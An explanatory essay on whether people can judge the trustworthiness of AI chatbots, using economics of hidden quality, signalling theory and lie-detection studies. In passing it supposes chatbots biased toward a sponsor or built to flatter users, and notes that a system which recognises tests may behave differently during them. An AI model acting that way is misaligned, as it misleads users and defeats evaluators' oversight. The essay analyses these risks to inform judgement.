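# How well people can judge whether a machine deserves trust

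## What trust, trustworthiness and calibration mean

Researchers who study trust in machines ask when people are willing to depend on an automated system, and whether that willingness matches how trustworthy the system is. Early work dealt with autopilots and factory controllers. Psychologists and philosophers now apply the same ideas to artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots built on language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text.

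Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together must decide whether to act on the answer. They cannot see how the system arrived at it, and they have no record of how often it has answered such questions correctly. The company that runs the system may well have test results. This is an information asymmetry, a situation in which one party to a dealing knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. The user has to rely on cues. A cue is any observable feature from which a person infers trustworthiness, such as a confident tone or a well-known brand, whether or not that feature is informative.

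Trust here is an attitude, the willingness to depend on another agent despite the risk of being harmed. Trustworthiness is the property of that agent that would justify trust. It consists of competence together with honest or benign conduct. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later researchers still take as their starting point, places trust in a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

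People also rely on systems they say they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, so far only a preprint, on moral advice from AI and from humans. Participants said they trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, but they revised their judgements to a similar degree on advice from either. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to attitudes, and questionnaire answers may not predict behaviour well.

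### Competence and honesty

The user cannot see how competent the chatbot is or what it is disposed to do. It could give the same wrong answer about the medicines because its training left it with poor information on drug interactions, because its maker built it to favour a sponsor's product, or because its maker built it to tell customers what they would like to hear.

Everett and colleagues describe this difference as one between performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust concerns whether a system is reliable and able, while moral trust concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust is an inference the user makes, so the machine need not actually be a moral agent. A system can be highly capable but deceptive, or sound in its aims but unreliable. People seem to weigh the two kinds of trust differently depending on the system. The review cites a preprint covering 20 AI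 systems, in which judgements of performance were the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, and judgements of morality were the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones.

Separating competence from honesty matters because they require different evidence. A long record of correct answers is good evidence of competence, but it is evidence of honesty only to the extent that it includes cases where misleading the user would have benefited someone. For example, solving ten thousand sums correctly doesn't show whether a chatbot will answer honestly about a sponsor's product.

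Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what the system does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers developed it). Honesty would fall under purpose, which may be the ground that users examine least. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that workers tend to assume a machine's purpose is good, even when its developers had selfish or malicious aims. If they are right, users are most trusting about the ground they are least able to check. Common measures of trust do not help settle the matter. One widely used scale of trust in automation, as Everett and colleagues note, includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", so a high total does not show which of the two a respondent had in mind.

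Everett and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness, which is what users believe about a system, from actual trustworthiness, the objective characteristics that make it worthy of trust. Either can exist without the other. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot program trust into it, because users form their own impressions from limited information. For example, the evidence is mixed on whether users trust an AI system more when they are given an intelligible explanation of how it works.

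It is hard to determine how trustworthy a general-purpose chatbot actually is. Araujo (2026), in *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, points out that people use these systems for so many purposes that one might have to assess trustworthiness separately for each use, or even for each answer to each user. Answers change with the wording, language and topic of a request, and they may change again when the company introduces a new model. Araujo also asks whether the trusted party is the chatbot, the underlying technology or the company. The answer may differ for the two parts of trustworthiness. Competence at answering questions about drug interactions belongs to the system, whereas a bias towards a sponsor's product would reflect a decision by the company.

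### Whether one can trust a machine at all

Many philosophers hold that the phrase "trust in AI" rests on a mistake. Their argument goes back to Annette Baier, who observed in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner by breaking but does not betray anyone. On Baier's account, it is fitting to feel betrayed when one counted on someone to act out of goodwill, and a clock has no goodwill.

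Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that when one person trusts another to do something, the truster is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent, and is vulnerable to what the other does. The truster may also feel betrayed if the other fails, and expects the other to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions but not those of betrayal and motive, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Some theorists would drop the motive condition and treat trust as a calculation of risk, but Ryan replies that they are then describing reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) similarly argues that saying one trusts a laptop or an AI tool is a metaphor for trusting its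 designers or users.

Some philosophers deny that trust requires a motive in whatever is trusted. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, holds that a climber trusts a rope by putting doubts about it out of mind, and that this distinctive form of trust needs no goodwill from the rope. Simion and Kelp, whose theory *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) discusses, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They derive a machine's obligations from its functions, both those its designer intended and those established by a history of successful performance. Karen Jones kept the requirement of goodwill in 1996 but interpreted it broadly. In the passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes, she said that one can trust firms and governments but not machinery. On her view, the person with the two medicines could at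 least trust the company.

Everett and colleagues leave the conceptual dispute open but reply that people do treat AI systems as objects of trust. In a preprint by members of the same group, participants accepted talk of trusting an AI as natural and sensible, but rejected talk of trusting the moon or a number. Part of the explanation may be anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or states to something that is not human. According to Araujo, minimal cues are enough to prompt it when the thing holds a conversation.

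Ryan anticipates this kind of reply when responding to Mark Coeckelbergh's proposal that machines which appear to people as social others may attract a "quasi trust". Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced. That may be so, but the answer concedes that people extend it, and misplaced trust can do harm whatever it is called. People also still need to judge machines even if they merely rely on them, as the owner of an alarm clock has to estimate how often it will fail. Honesty is the harder case because a machine may have no honest or dishonest motives. It can still have a stable tendency to produce misleading statements, and a user who acts on one is no better off if there was no ill will behind it.

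### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

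Discrimination is the ability to tell a system's good outputs from its bad ones, or good systems from bad ones. Lee and See use a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust.

An invented example shows why both ideas are necessary. A system answers 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. Anna expects 70% accuracy on every question, Ben expects 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, and Carla expects 90% on all of them. Working alone, each person would answer 65% of either kind correctly, and each follows the system wherever they expect it to do better than that.

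| User | Expects on easy questions | Expects on hard questions | Follows the system on | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 70% | all questions | 70 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | easy questions only | 77.5 |
| Carla | 90% | 90% | all questions | 70 |

A user who always follows the system gets 45 easy questions and 25 hard ones right, for a total of 70. Ben follows the system on the easy questions and answers the hard ones himself. He gets the same 45 easy questions right and 65% of the 50 hard ones, or 32.5, for an expected total of 77.5. A user who ignored the system would score 65.

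Anna is perfectly calibrated on average but has no discrimination. Carla overestimates the system's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. They score the same because both expect accuracy above 65% on every question and therefore always follow the system. Anna's better calibration would help only if the system were worse. Suppose its accuracy on the hard questions fell to 30%, lowering its overall accuracy to 60%. If Anna's expectation fell to match, she would stop following the system and score 65, while Carla, still expecting 90%, would keep following it and score 60.

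Discrimination without calibration can be just as useless. A user who expected 60% accuracy on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones would rank the two kinds correctly, but would never use the system's help because they would never expect it to beat 65%.

Ben's advantage also depends on the assumption that he does equally well on both kinds of question. Knowing where a system is weak helps only if the user, or someone the user can turn to, is stronger there. If Ben had been right on 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, he would still average 65% on his own, but following the system only on the easy questions would give him 70%, the same as always following it.

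An even finer discrimination is between single answers. Someone who could recognise each of the system's 30 wrong answers, and who got 65% of those questions right unaided, would score 89.5. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information shows it is wrong, hinders this kind of checking.

In the example, Ben has two things that users of real systems seldom have, a reliable way to sort the questions and correct figures for each kind. Researchers who measure calibration in experiments know how accurate the system is. The person with the two medicines does not, and nothing marks the questions on which the chatbot is weak. These might be the difficult questions or the ones in which its maker has an interest. The arithmetic would be the same in either case, but the user would have to look for different cues. One line of argument holds that the cues people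 learned to read in one another carry no information about machines. If so, Ben cannot sort the questions and can at best do as well as Anna.

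## Theories of why untrustworthy machines may be hard to recognise

The company that makes a system may know the system's weaknesses but has reasons to keep them to itself. Economists studied the same problem in markets for ordinary goods long before anyone applied their ideas to chatbots. Their models show how harm can arise when buyers can't judge quality, even if nobody tells an outright lie.

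### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

Suppose half the products in a market are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth 40, and buyers cannot tell them apart. The average product is worth 70, so buyers offer 70. Sellers of the good products want at least 80, so they leave. Buyers realise that only the products worth 40 remain, and the price falls to 40. Each unsold good product is a loss of 20, the difference between the 100 it was worth to a buyer and the 80 its seller would have accepted.

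The outcome depends on the share of good products. If two thirds were good, the average value would be 80 and the sellers of the good products would stay. Even a small increase in the share of bad products would then drive all the good ones out.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, models a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars but buyers do not. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of p/2 and is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody trades. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money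 that cheated buyers lose.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI systems, which can appear highly accurate and still have hidden defects. In theory, good sellers could keep the market working by proving their quality. A seller whose product was worth 100 would publish the proof, and buyers would assume that a product without proof was worth 40. With many grades of quality, the same reasoning applies to each grade in turn, until every seller except the worst has disclosed. This works only if proof costs little and buyers can verify it. Erlei and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can instead choose favourable test results to publish, underreport limitations and safety risks, and make important details hard to follow.

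The comparison with used cars is imperfect because many chatbots are free or cost a flat monthly fee, so their price doesn't fall when users become suspicious. Quality can still suffer because makers get little in return for spending on accuracy that users cannot see, whereas users notice a pleasant manner at once.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect beforehand, with experience goods such as wine, whose quality they learn by consuming them. The buyer of a used car likewise finds out eventually whether it runs. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, usually illustrated by repairs and medical treatment, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still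 worry after a repair is done and paid for, because the expert may have charged for work that was unnecessary or never done.

A chatbot's advice on whether two medicines are safe together is often a credence good, meaning that the user cannot judge its quality even after acting on it. If the chatbot says the combination is safe and nothing happens, the answer may have been right or the user may have been lucky. If it warns against the combination and the user follows the advice, the user never learns whether the combination would have done harm. Other answers, such as code that either runs or crashes, are easy to check after use, which makes them experience goods. Because the same chatbot gives both kinds of answer, a user may carry confidence over from the answers they can check to the ones they cannot.

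*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) models the loss that can arise when an expert knows more than the customer. A customer has a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and solving either is worth 10. Only the expert can see which it is. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. If nothing restrains them, self-interested experts always supply the cheap treatment and charge the price of the expensive one. Customers expect this. Because the treatment will work only half the time and they can get 1.6 by staying away, they pay at most 3 (prices are whole numbers). On average, customers gain 2 and experts gain 1, for a total of 3. Honest treatment would have produced 10 at an average cost of 4, for a total gain of 6, so the expert's private knowledge halves the gain.

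Real markets for expert services often work better than the model predicts. Erlei attributes this partly to experts being more honest than the model assumes and customers trusting them more than it predicts. With a machine, such honesty would have to come from whoever sets its objectives.

### Signals that cheats cannot afford

Good sellers can escape the lemons problem by doing something that bad sellers would not copy. Signalling theory, as Przepiorka and Berger describe it in *Signaling Theory Evolving*, concerns a sender who wants to persuade a receiver of a fact the receiver doesn't know, such as a quality of the sender. A costly signal is a cue that stays informative because an untrustworthy agent would lose more than it gained by faking it.

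Suppose being trusted is worth 10, and a trustworthy person loses 4 by sending a signal that earns trust, while an untrustworthy person loses 12. Only trustworthy people would send it, because they would gain 6 overall and untrustworthy people would lose 2. If being trusted were worth 15, the signal would fail, because untrustworthy people would gain 3 by sending it. A cue that works between neighbours may therefore fail when much more is at stake.

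The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help to signal who can be trusted. He was addressing a problem of commitment, which Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates with Thomas Schelling's story of a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper would release his victim if she promised not to give evidence against him. She will readily promise, but he has no reason to believe her, because she would lose nothing by breaking the promise once she is free. He might believe someone who plainly could not break a promise without misery. Frank argued that guilt and similar emotions bind people in this way, and that their outward signs, such as blushing, are hard to produce or suppress at will. He didn't expect these emotions to make everyone honest. If nearly everyone were honest, checking would not be worth the effort, and cheats would prosper until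 they were common enough to make it worthwhile.

According to *Emotions as strategic signals*, Frank's theory relies on a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", which has met with devastating criticism. Constrained maximization is the idea that rational people can bind themselves to cooperate with others of the same disposition. The objection concerns whether emotions can sustain cooperation among rational players, so blushing could still be hard to fake even if Frank was wrong about that.

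Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta gave a more general account in their 2001 essay *Trust in Signs*. They called the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy krypta and the visible features that stand for them manifesta. People deciding whether to trust a stranger can judge whether the stranger has the krypta only by judging whether the manifesta are genuine. A cheat mimics whatever manifesta are easy enough to copy.

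Making an untrustworthy machine seem trustworthy may cost its maker very little. Suppose a maker can give any system a calm and candid manner at a cost of 1, whether or not the system is sound, and that being trusted is worth 10. Makers of trustworthy and untrustworthy systems would each gain 9 from the manner, so both will supply it, and users can't use it to tell the systems apart. The cost per user should be low in practice, because a maker pays for the training once and can then run any number of copies.

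Makers could still send other costly signals, such as the guarantees Akerlof mentions, which move the risk from the buyer to the seller. If a maker promises to pay 50 for every wrong answer that a user relied on, a system that errs 5% of the time would cost its maker 2.5 per answer, and one that errs 30% of the time would cost 15. If each answer that users trust is worth 10 to the maker, only the maker of the better system can afford the promise. But someone has to notice the errors. If users discover just one in five, the worse system costs its maker only 3 per answer, and both makers can offer the guarantee. The signals that would help buyers most are therefore weaker for credence goods.

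### Reading a human cue on a machine

Bayes' rule shows how far a cue should change a belief. Suppose 80% of people are trustworthy, and a certain open, steady manner appears in 80% of trustworthy people and 40% of untrustworthy ones. Among 100 people, 72 would have this manner, of whom 64 would be trustworthy. Seeing it should therefore raise an observer's confidence that a person is trustworthy from 80% to 64/72, or about 89%.

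Now suppose 80% of machines are also trustworthy, but 98% of both trustworthy and untrustworthy machines show the manner. Out of 1,000 machines, 784 trustworthy ones and 196 untrustworthy ones will show it. A user who sees the manner should therefore still put the chance that the machine is trustworthy at 784/980, or 80%. A user who reads the machine as if it were a person will put it at 89%.

| Case | Trustworthy ones that show the cue | Untrustworthy ones that show the cue | Belief if the cue is present | Belief if it is absent |
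|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% | 89% | 57% |
| Machines, cue equally common in both kinds | 98% | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines, cue more common in untrustworthy ones | 90% | 98% | 79% | 95% |

The bottom row shows the case where makers of poor systems work harder to give them a polished manner than makers of good systems do. In that case, a polished machine deserves slightly less trust than average, and an awkward one deserves considerably more.

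If a cue is twice as common among trustworthy people as among untrustworthy ones, a user who reads it the same way in a machine will double their odds that the machine is trustworthy, from 4 to 1 (80%) to 8 to 1 (89%). This changes a decision only if the user's threshold for acting lies between those two percentages. Three independent cues of the same strength would raise the odds to 32 to 1 (97%). A chatbot can show fluency, courtesy and apparent candour in a single conversation. If all three are equally common in good and bad systems, the user's belief should stay at 80%.

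The 80% and 40% are invented, and the size of the mistake depends on how informative the cues are among people. Experiments on lie detection suggest that people do not read one another very well. If a cue were only 1.2 times as common among trustworthy people as among untrustworthy ones, it would justify a rise from 80% to 83%, and someone who read people correctly would have little to unlearn when judging machines. The problem would then be that people put too much faith in cues when judging both humans and machines.

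### Epistemic vigilance

The Bayesian example has users accept a cue at face value, but people also check what others tell them. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) claims that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for doing so, which keep communication worthwhile despite the risk of misinformation. The reasoning resembles Akerlof's. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them freely, and listeners would eventually do better to stop listening. Since people still listen, they presumably have some way to filter what they hear.

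Listeners check the source of a claim as well as its content. Sperber and colleagues consider a source's honesty a greater problem than its competence. Other people's interests often overlap with the listener's but rarely match them exactly, and a speaker sometimes gains by misleading.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier argues that people are less gullible than is often assumed, and that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns persuade far fewer people than their reputation suggests. People tend to reject claims that conflict with their beliefs unless they are given good arguments or have reason to trust the source. When they are too tired or distracted to evaluate a message, they fall back on their prior beliefs rather than simply accepting it. If Mercier is right, people should resist a chatbot's false claims as much as they resist a politician's.

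Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts this account of human communication but denies that it applies to AI. A fluent, confident human speaker risks their reputation, has interests that listeners can weigh, and faces consequences over time if that confidence proves unfounded. These stakes make the speaker's manner informative. Developers train language models towards the output that readers prefer, and readers prefer fluent, confident text. The models therefore sound like trustworthy speakers but have no such stakes. Kubsch concludes that people's vigilance still works as it did before, but that it relies on cues that no longer indicate trustworthiness.

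*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, whereas trust in people who hedge is more resilient. Confidence is therefore a useful signal among people, because those who are often wrong lose the most credibility by expressing it. Ulmer and colleagues also examined five commercial language models and found no consistent link between how confidently the models worded their answers and how accurate those answers were. In some cases strong and weak wording matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, and in others the relationship was reversed. A confident tone may therefore be informative in one system and misleading in another, and the user rarely knows which applies.

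Kubsch describes how readers can accept a confident-sounding claim even when they know enough to object. Readers quickly and automatically check every message against the beliefs it brings to mind. The result determines how much scrutiny the claim seems to need, and because scrutiny takes effort, they begin it only when that need exceeds a threshold. In his example, a student asks why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. The AI answers that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so a little energy is lost on every bounce. This is wrong because gravity does an equal amount of positive work as the ball falls back. The student may know that and sense that something does not fit, but the technical vocabulary raises their trust enough to keep the apparent need for scrutiny below the threshold.

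It is also harder to ask the usual questions about a source when the source is a machine. People can often trace a person's claim back to whoever made it first, but a language model's answer draws on more sources than the model can list. Citations help somewhat. In one check that Kubsch cites, 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, and a false reference looks just like a real one. But users can look up a reference, unlike a tone of voice.

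Kubsch goes too far in saying that nothing real remains for source vigilance to work on, because chatbots come from companies with brands. Akerlof observed that a brand lets buyers retaliate by buying elsewhere. But a chatbot company's reputation depends on the product as a whole and only a little on any one answer, and its name looks the same above good and bad answers. A brand could therefore help users reach the right average level of trust, as Anna did, without helping them see which answers to doubt.

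Users can also check a claim against what they already know, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A false claim about something they know well should arouse suspicion, so Mercier's argument still has force here. But people consult chatbots largely about things they do not know. Ulmer and colleagues note that users who treat language models as sources of information lack the knowledge to judge whether an answer is plausible and cannot see the intent behind it.

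Most of this remains theory. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured people's disposition to be vigilant and tested it in the cases that matter most, where the AI is confidently wrong. His argument implies that trust will rise with fluency and confidence even when accuracy stays the same, and that users will catch errors in fields they know but miss them elsewhere. It also implies that when users cannot check the content, they will be worse at telling good machines from bad ones than at telling good human advisers from bad ones. If Mercier's account extends to machines, people faced with an implausible answer should keep their own view however well the machine expresses it.

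### The view that experts were never transparent

On another view, the comparison with human experts overstates how well people judge those experts. Patients cannot detect a bad surgeon from the surgeon's manner, so they rely on a licence, a hospital's reputation and the word of another doctor. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much of what anyone knows rests on this kind of reliance on others. A layperson may have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, without being able to follow them. Scientists depend on colleagues in other specialities in the same way, since modern research requires more knowledge than any one of them has.

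Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people qualified to judge them (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their past record. He thought the past record was the most promising. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the eclipse comes on the predicted day. He was warier of relying on how many people agree with an expert. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, however many there are. The same caution applies when a user checks one chatbot's answer by asking another that learned from much the same text.

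Each kind of evidence has a counterpart for machines. Independent laboratories can test machines, professional bodies can certify them, journalists can investigate their makers' interests, and users can publish reports of the machines' failures. Akerlof's licences and brands are similar institutions. If people have always depended on such institutions to judge experts, a machine without a readable face poses no new problem. Society would need to build an equivalent of the licensing system it built for surgeons.

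Work on the evolution of trust gives this view some support. In a trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum of money to hand to a partner. The experimenter typically triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. A selfish partner would give back nothing, yet investors usually hand something over. *Evolutionary Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* (Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson) describes simulations that may explain why. Each simulated investor chose among several partners, knowing how much some, but not all, had returned in the past, and each learned from the most successful players. A willingness to gamble on unknown partners could evolve when known partners returned little and the population as a whole had become generous. This willingness also forced known partners to compete with strangers. Trusting was profitable because some information about past conduct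 was available in the population, although none of the simulated players read faces or voices.

The view is less convincing about how people behave when records are available. Wilson and colleagues cite research on Airbnb, the accommodation website, in which how trustworthy people found a listing was more closely associated with the host's photograph than with the host's reputation score. Users of a chatbot may similarly judge it by its manner, even when its test results are published.

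A machine's track record may not describe the machine now in use, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a surgeon's record describes the same person from one year to the next. Credentials may also be weaker evidence of a machine's abilities. The bar exam tests only a sample of the abilities a lawyer needs, but people who pass usually have the others too, because in people these abilities tend to develop together. A machine can pass the same exam without having the others. Only some predictions can be checked as clearly as the prediction of an eclipse. When answers are credence goods, meaning that users cannot judge their quality even after using them, a record of satisfied users shows only that the answers pleased people, which is what the training aimed at.

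Unlike Kubsch's view, Goldman's predicts that people will judge machines about as well as unfamiliar human experts, provided they have equally good records of both. Reliable records should improve their choices, and once they have such records, the machine's manner should matter little. Where records are poor, people should judge both machines and human experts badly.

### The view that machines are easier to check than people

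There is also a case that machines should be easier to judge than people. A patient who suspects a doctor of favouring a drug company can compare a few visits at most, and the doctor remembers earlier questions and may guess their purpose. A tester can put the same question to a thousand copies of a chatbot, changing one detail at a time, and no copy has a record of the others' conversations.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 2,000 times to choose between two equally good products. In half the trials, the first product comes from the chatbot's sponsor, and in the other half neither does. The chatbot picks the first product 60% of the time when it is the sponsor's and 50% of the time when it is not. This 10-point gap is strong evidence of bias, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 percentage points between samples of this size. No one could run such a test on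 a doctor. The test is also directly relevant to judging the chatbot's honesty.

Testers can also keep complete logs of what a machine does, and researchers with access can examine the computations behind an answer, although they understand them only in part. A machine's maker may even be able to state its objective, whereas nobody can publish a doctor's motives in the same way. Erlei points out that an expert who delegates decisions to a language model can give it an aim and disclose that aim to customers. In his experiments, this disclosure made markets considerably more efficient.

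Wilson and colleagues describe simulations in which blind trust didn't evolve when the past conduct of many players was visible, since investors did better by choosing the best partner they knew of. Because trust is a way of coping with missing information, they would rather supply the information, and they favour transparency and accountability for AI over trust in it. They suggest, for example, that each robot carry a code that people can scan to learn its maker, purpose and capabilities. But they doubt that transparency will be enough while people treat machines as human. People have biases about whom to trust, and a machine designed to exploit those biases can do so more easily than an unscrupulous person can.

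Repeated tests can also fail to reveal an untrustworthy machine. If a system passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. That rate would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances may never come up in testing, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

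The company can examine the logs and the model's internal workings, but the person asking about two medicines can't. That person sees only a published result and has to trust whoever reports it. For ordinary users, the advantage of inspection therefore depends on the institutions that Goldman and Akerlof described. Without those institutions, inspection could even widen the information asymmetry, because the maker would learn much more about the system while the user learned nothing.

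If machines are easier to check than people, specialists with full access should identify untrustworthy systems more reliably than anyone identifies untrustworthy people, and they should improve as they run more tests and gain deeper access. Ordinary users should improve only when they receive the specialists' findings in a form they can use. The view would be weakened if specialists repeatedly missed serious faults despite full access, but not if users who see only the chatbot's answers judged poorly, because they lack the access and tests it depends on.

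## Experiments on recognising untrustworthy people

Kubsch's argument that machines defeat people's vigilance assumes that a human speaker's manner is informative. If people can barely tell honest speakers from dishonest ones, they lose little by turning from a person to a chatbot. Most psychologists testing this ability have asked people to distinguish lies from truths. Others have asked them to predict whether a stranger would cooperate in a game played for money, or to judge a stranger from a photograph.

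### Telling lies from truths

In a typical experiment, some volunteers make true and false statements, and others try to say which are which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged the statements of 4,435 strangers. The judges usually heard as many lies as truths, so they would have scored 50% by guessing. They averaged 54%, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. The gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

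Results varied little between experiments. Half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%. Bond and DePaulo attributed the best score, 73%, to luck on a short test. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. The groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

Bond and DePaulo nevertheless warn against dismissing the ability. Truths seemed more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a bigger difference than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. People can detect some difference, but too little to help much in deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

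People seem to pick up signs of untrustworthiness from words and voices. Those who watched silent video scored 50.5%, while those who also had sound scored 54%. In direct comparisons, even people who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video. A person typing questions to a chatbot therefore loses little by not seeing a face.

The visible signs that people look for may mislead them. According to Bond and DePaulo, people around the world imagine liars as anxious and ashamed, fidgeting and avoiding eye contact. But most liars find their lies easy to justify and feel little guilt. Speakers who look tense often badly want to be believed, whether or not they are lying. This counts against Robert Frank's theory that guilt gives cheats away, at least for everyday lies.

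Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond later asked whether people fail to spot lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the right ones are weak. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), they compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that goes with actual lying, and found that the two overlapped considerably. People's stated beliefs about liars were often wrong, but their intuitive judgements relied on roughly the right cues. Those cues carried little information. Bella DePaulo and others had already reviewed 158 possible cues in 2003 and found that most had no connection with lying.

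Written statements may contain more information than people use. In *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether a short text about someone's weekend plans was true. The judges were right only 46% of the time, while a language model trained on such texts was right 67% of the time. The judges knew that half the statements were lies, yet only 19% of them accused the writer of lying. An accusation cost the writer £2, so some judges may have held back out of kindness, and those who could not tell lies from truths lost nothing by holding back.

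Experience does not seem to help much. Bond and DePaulo found no difference in accuracy between professionals, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and people without such experience who judged the same statements. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a dispute over whether a few people are unusually good at detecting lies. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman hold that a minority of psychotherapists readily spot lies about feelings and that some police officers readily spot lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo reply that some people score high on short tests by chance. Their second meta-analysis, published in 2008, corrected for this and found that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, though they differ more in how readily they believe others.

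### When lies are rare

Lies are probably much less common in ordinary life than in these experiments. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 statements are lies and people judge them as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's volunteers did. They will recognise 47 of the 100 lies and 549 of the 900 truths, so about 60% of their judgements will be right. But they will also call 351 truths lies. Only 47 of their 398 accusations, or about 12%, will be correct, compared with 10% if they picked statements at random.

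| Share of statements that are lies | Judgements that are right | Accusations that are right | Judgements that are right if one believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% | 29% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 1% | 61% | 1% | 99% |

If fewer than about 45% of statements were lies, someone who believed everything would be right more often than these judges. But that person would never catch a lie, and a missed lie may do far more harm than a false accusation. When 10% of statements are lies, the judges doubt about seven and a half honest statements for each lie they catch. That many false alarms may be acceptable if doubt leads only to a quick check, but not if it ends a friendship.

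The calculation assumes that people are equally suspicious however common lies are. Bond and DePaulo point out that people may be more suspicious where they expect lies, and that liars who can choose their targets should go where people are most trusting. Hee Sun Park and the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed the same calculation in 2001. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that accuracy in later experiments depended on the share of honest messages as he and Park had predicted.

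Judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so a truth was only about 1.15 times as likely as a lie to seem true. If impressions are as weak a guide to a person's character as to a single statement, a good impression should raise confidence in that person from 80% to about 82%, rather than to 89% as in the invented example of Bayes' rule. Users who gave a machine's manner only the weight that a person's manner deserves would then be only slightly too trusting.

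### Why people believe by default

Levine now regards truth bias as useful, though he at first thought it came from lazy or flawed thinking. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others say unless something triggers suspicion, and that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a warning from someone else, or a clash with known facts. Communication would hardly work if listeners questioned every sentence, and most people are honest most of the time. Levine thinks the benefits of easy communication outweigh the harm from an occasional lie.

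In their account of epistemic vigilance, Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners routinely check what they hear, whereas Levine argues that listeners may not check at all until something prompts them. If Levine is right, people who ask a chatbot about two medicines will often accept its answer without considering whether to trust it.

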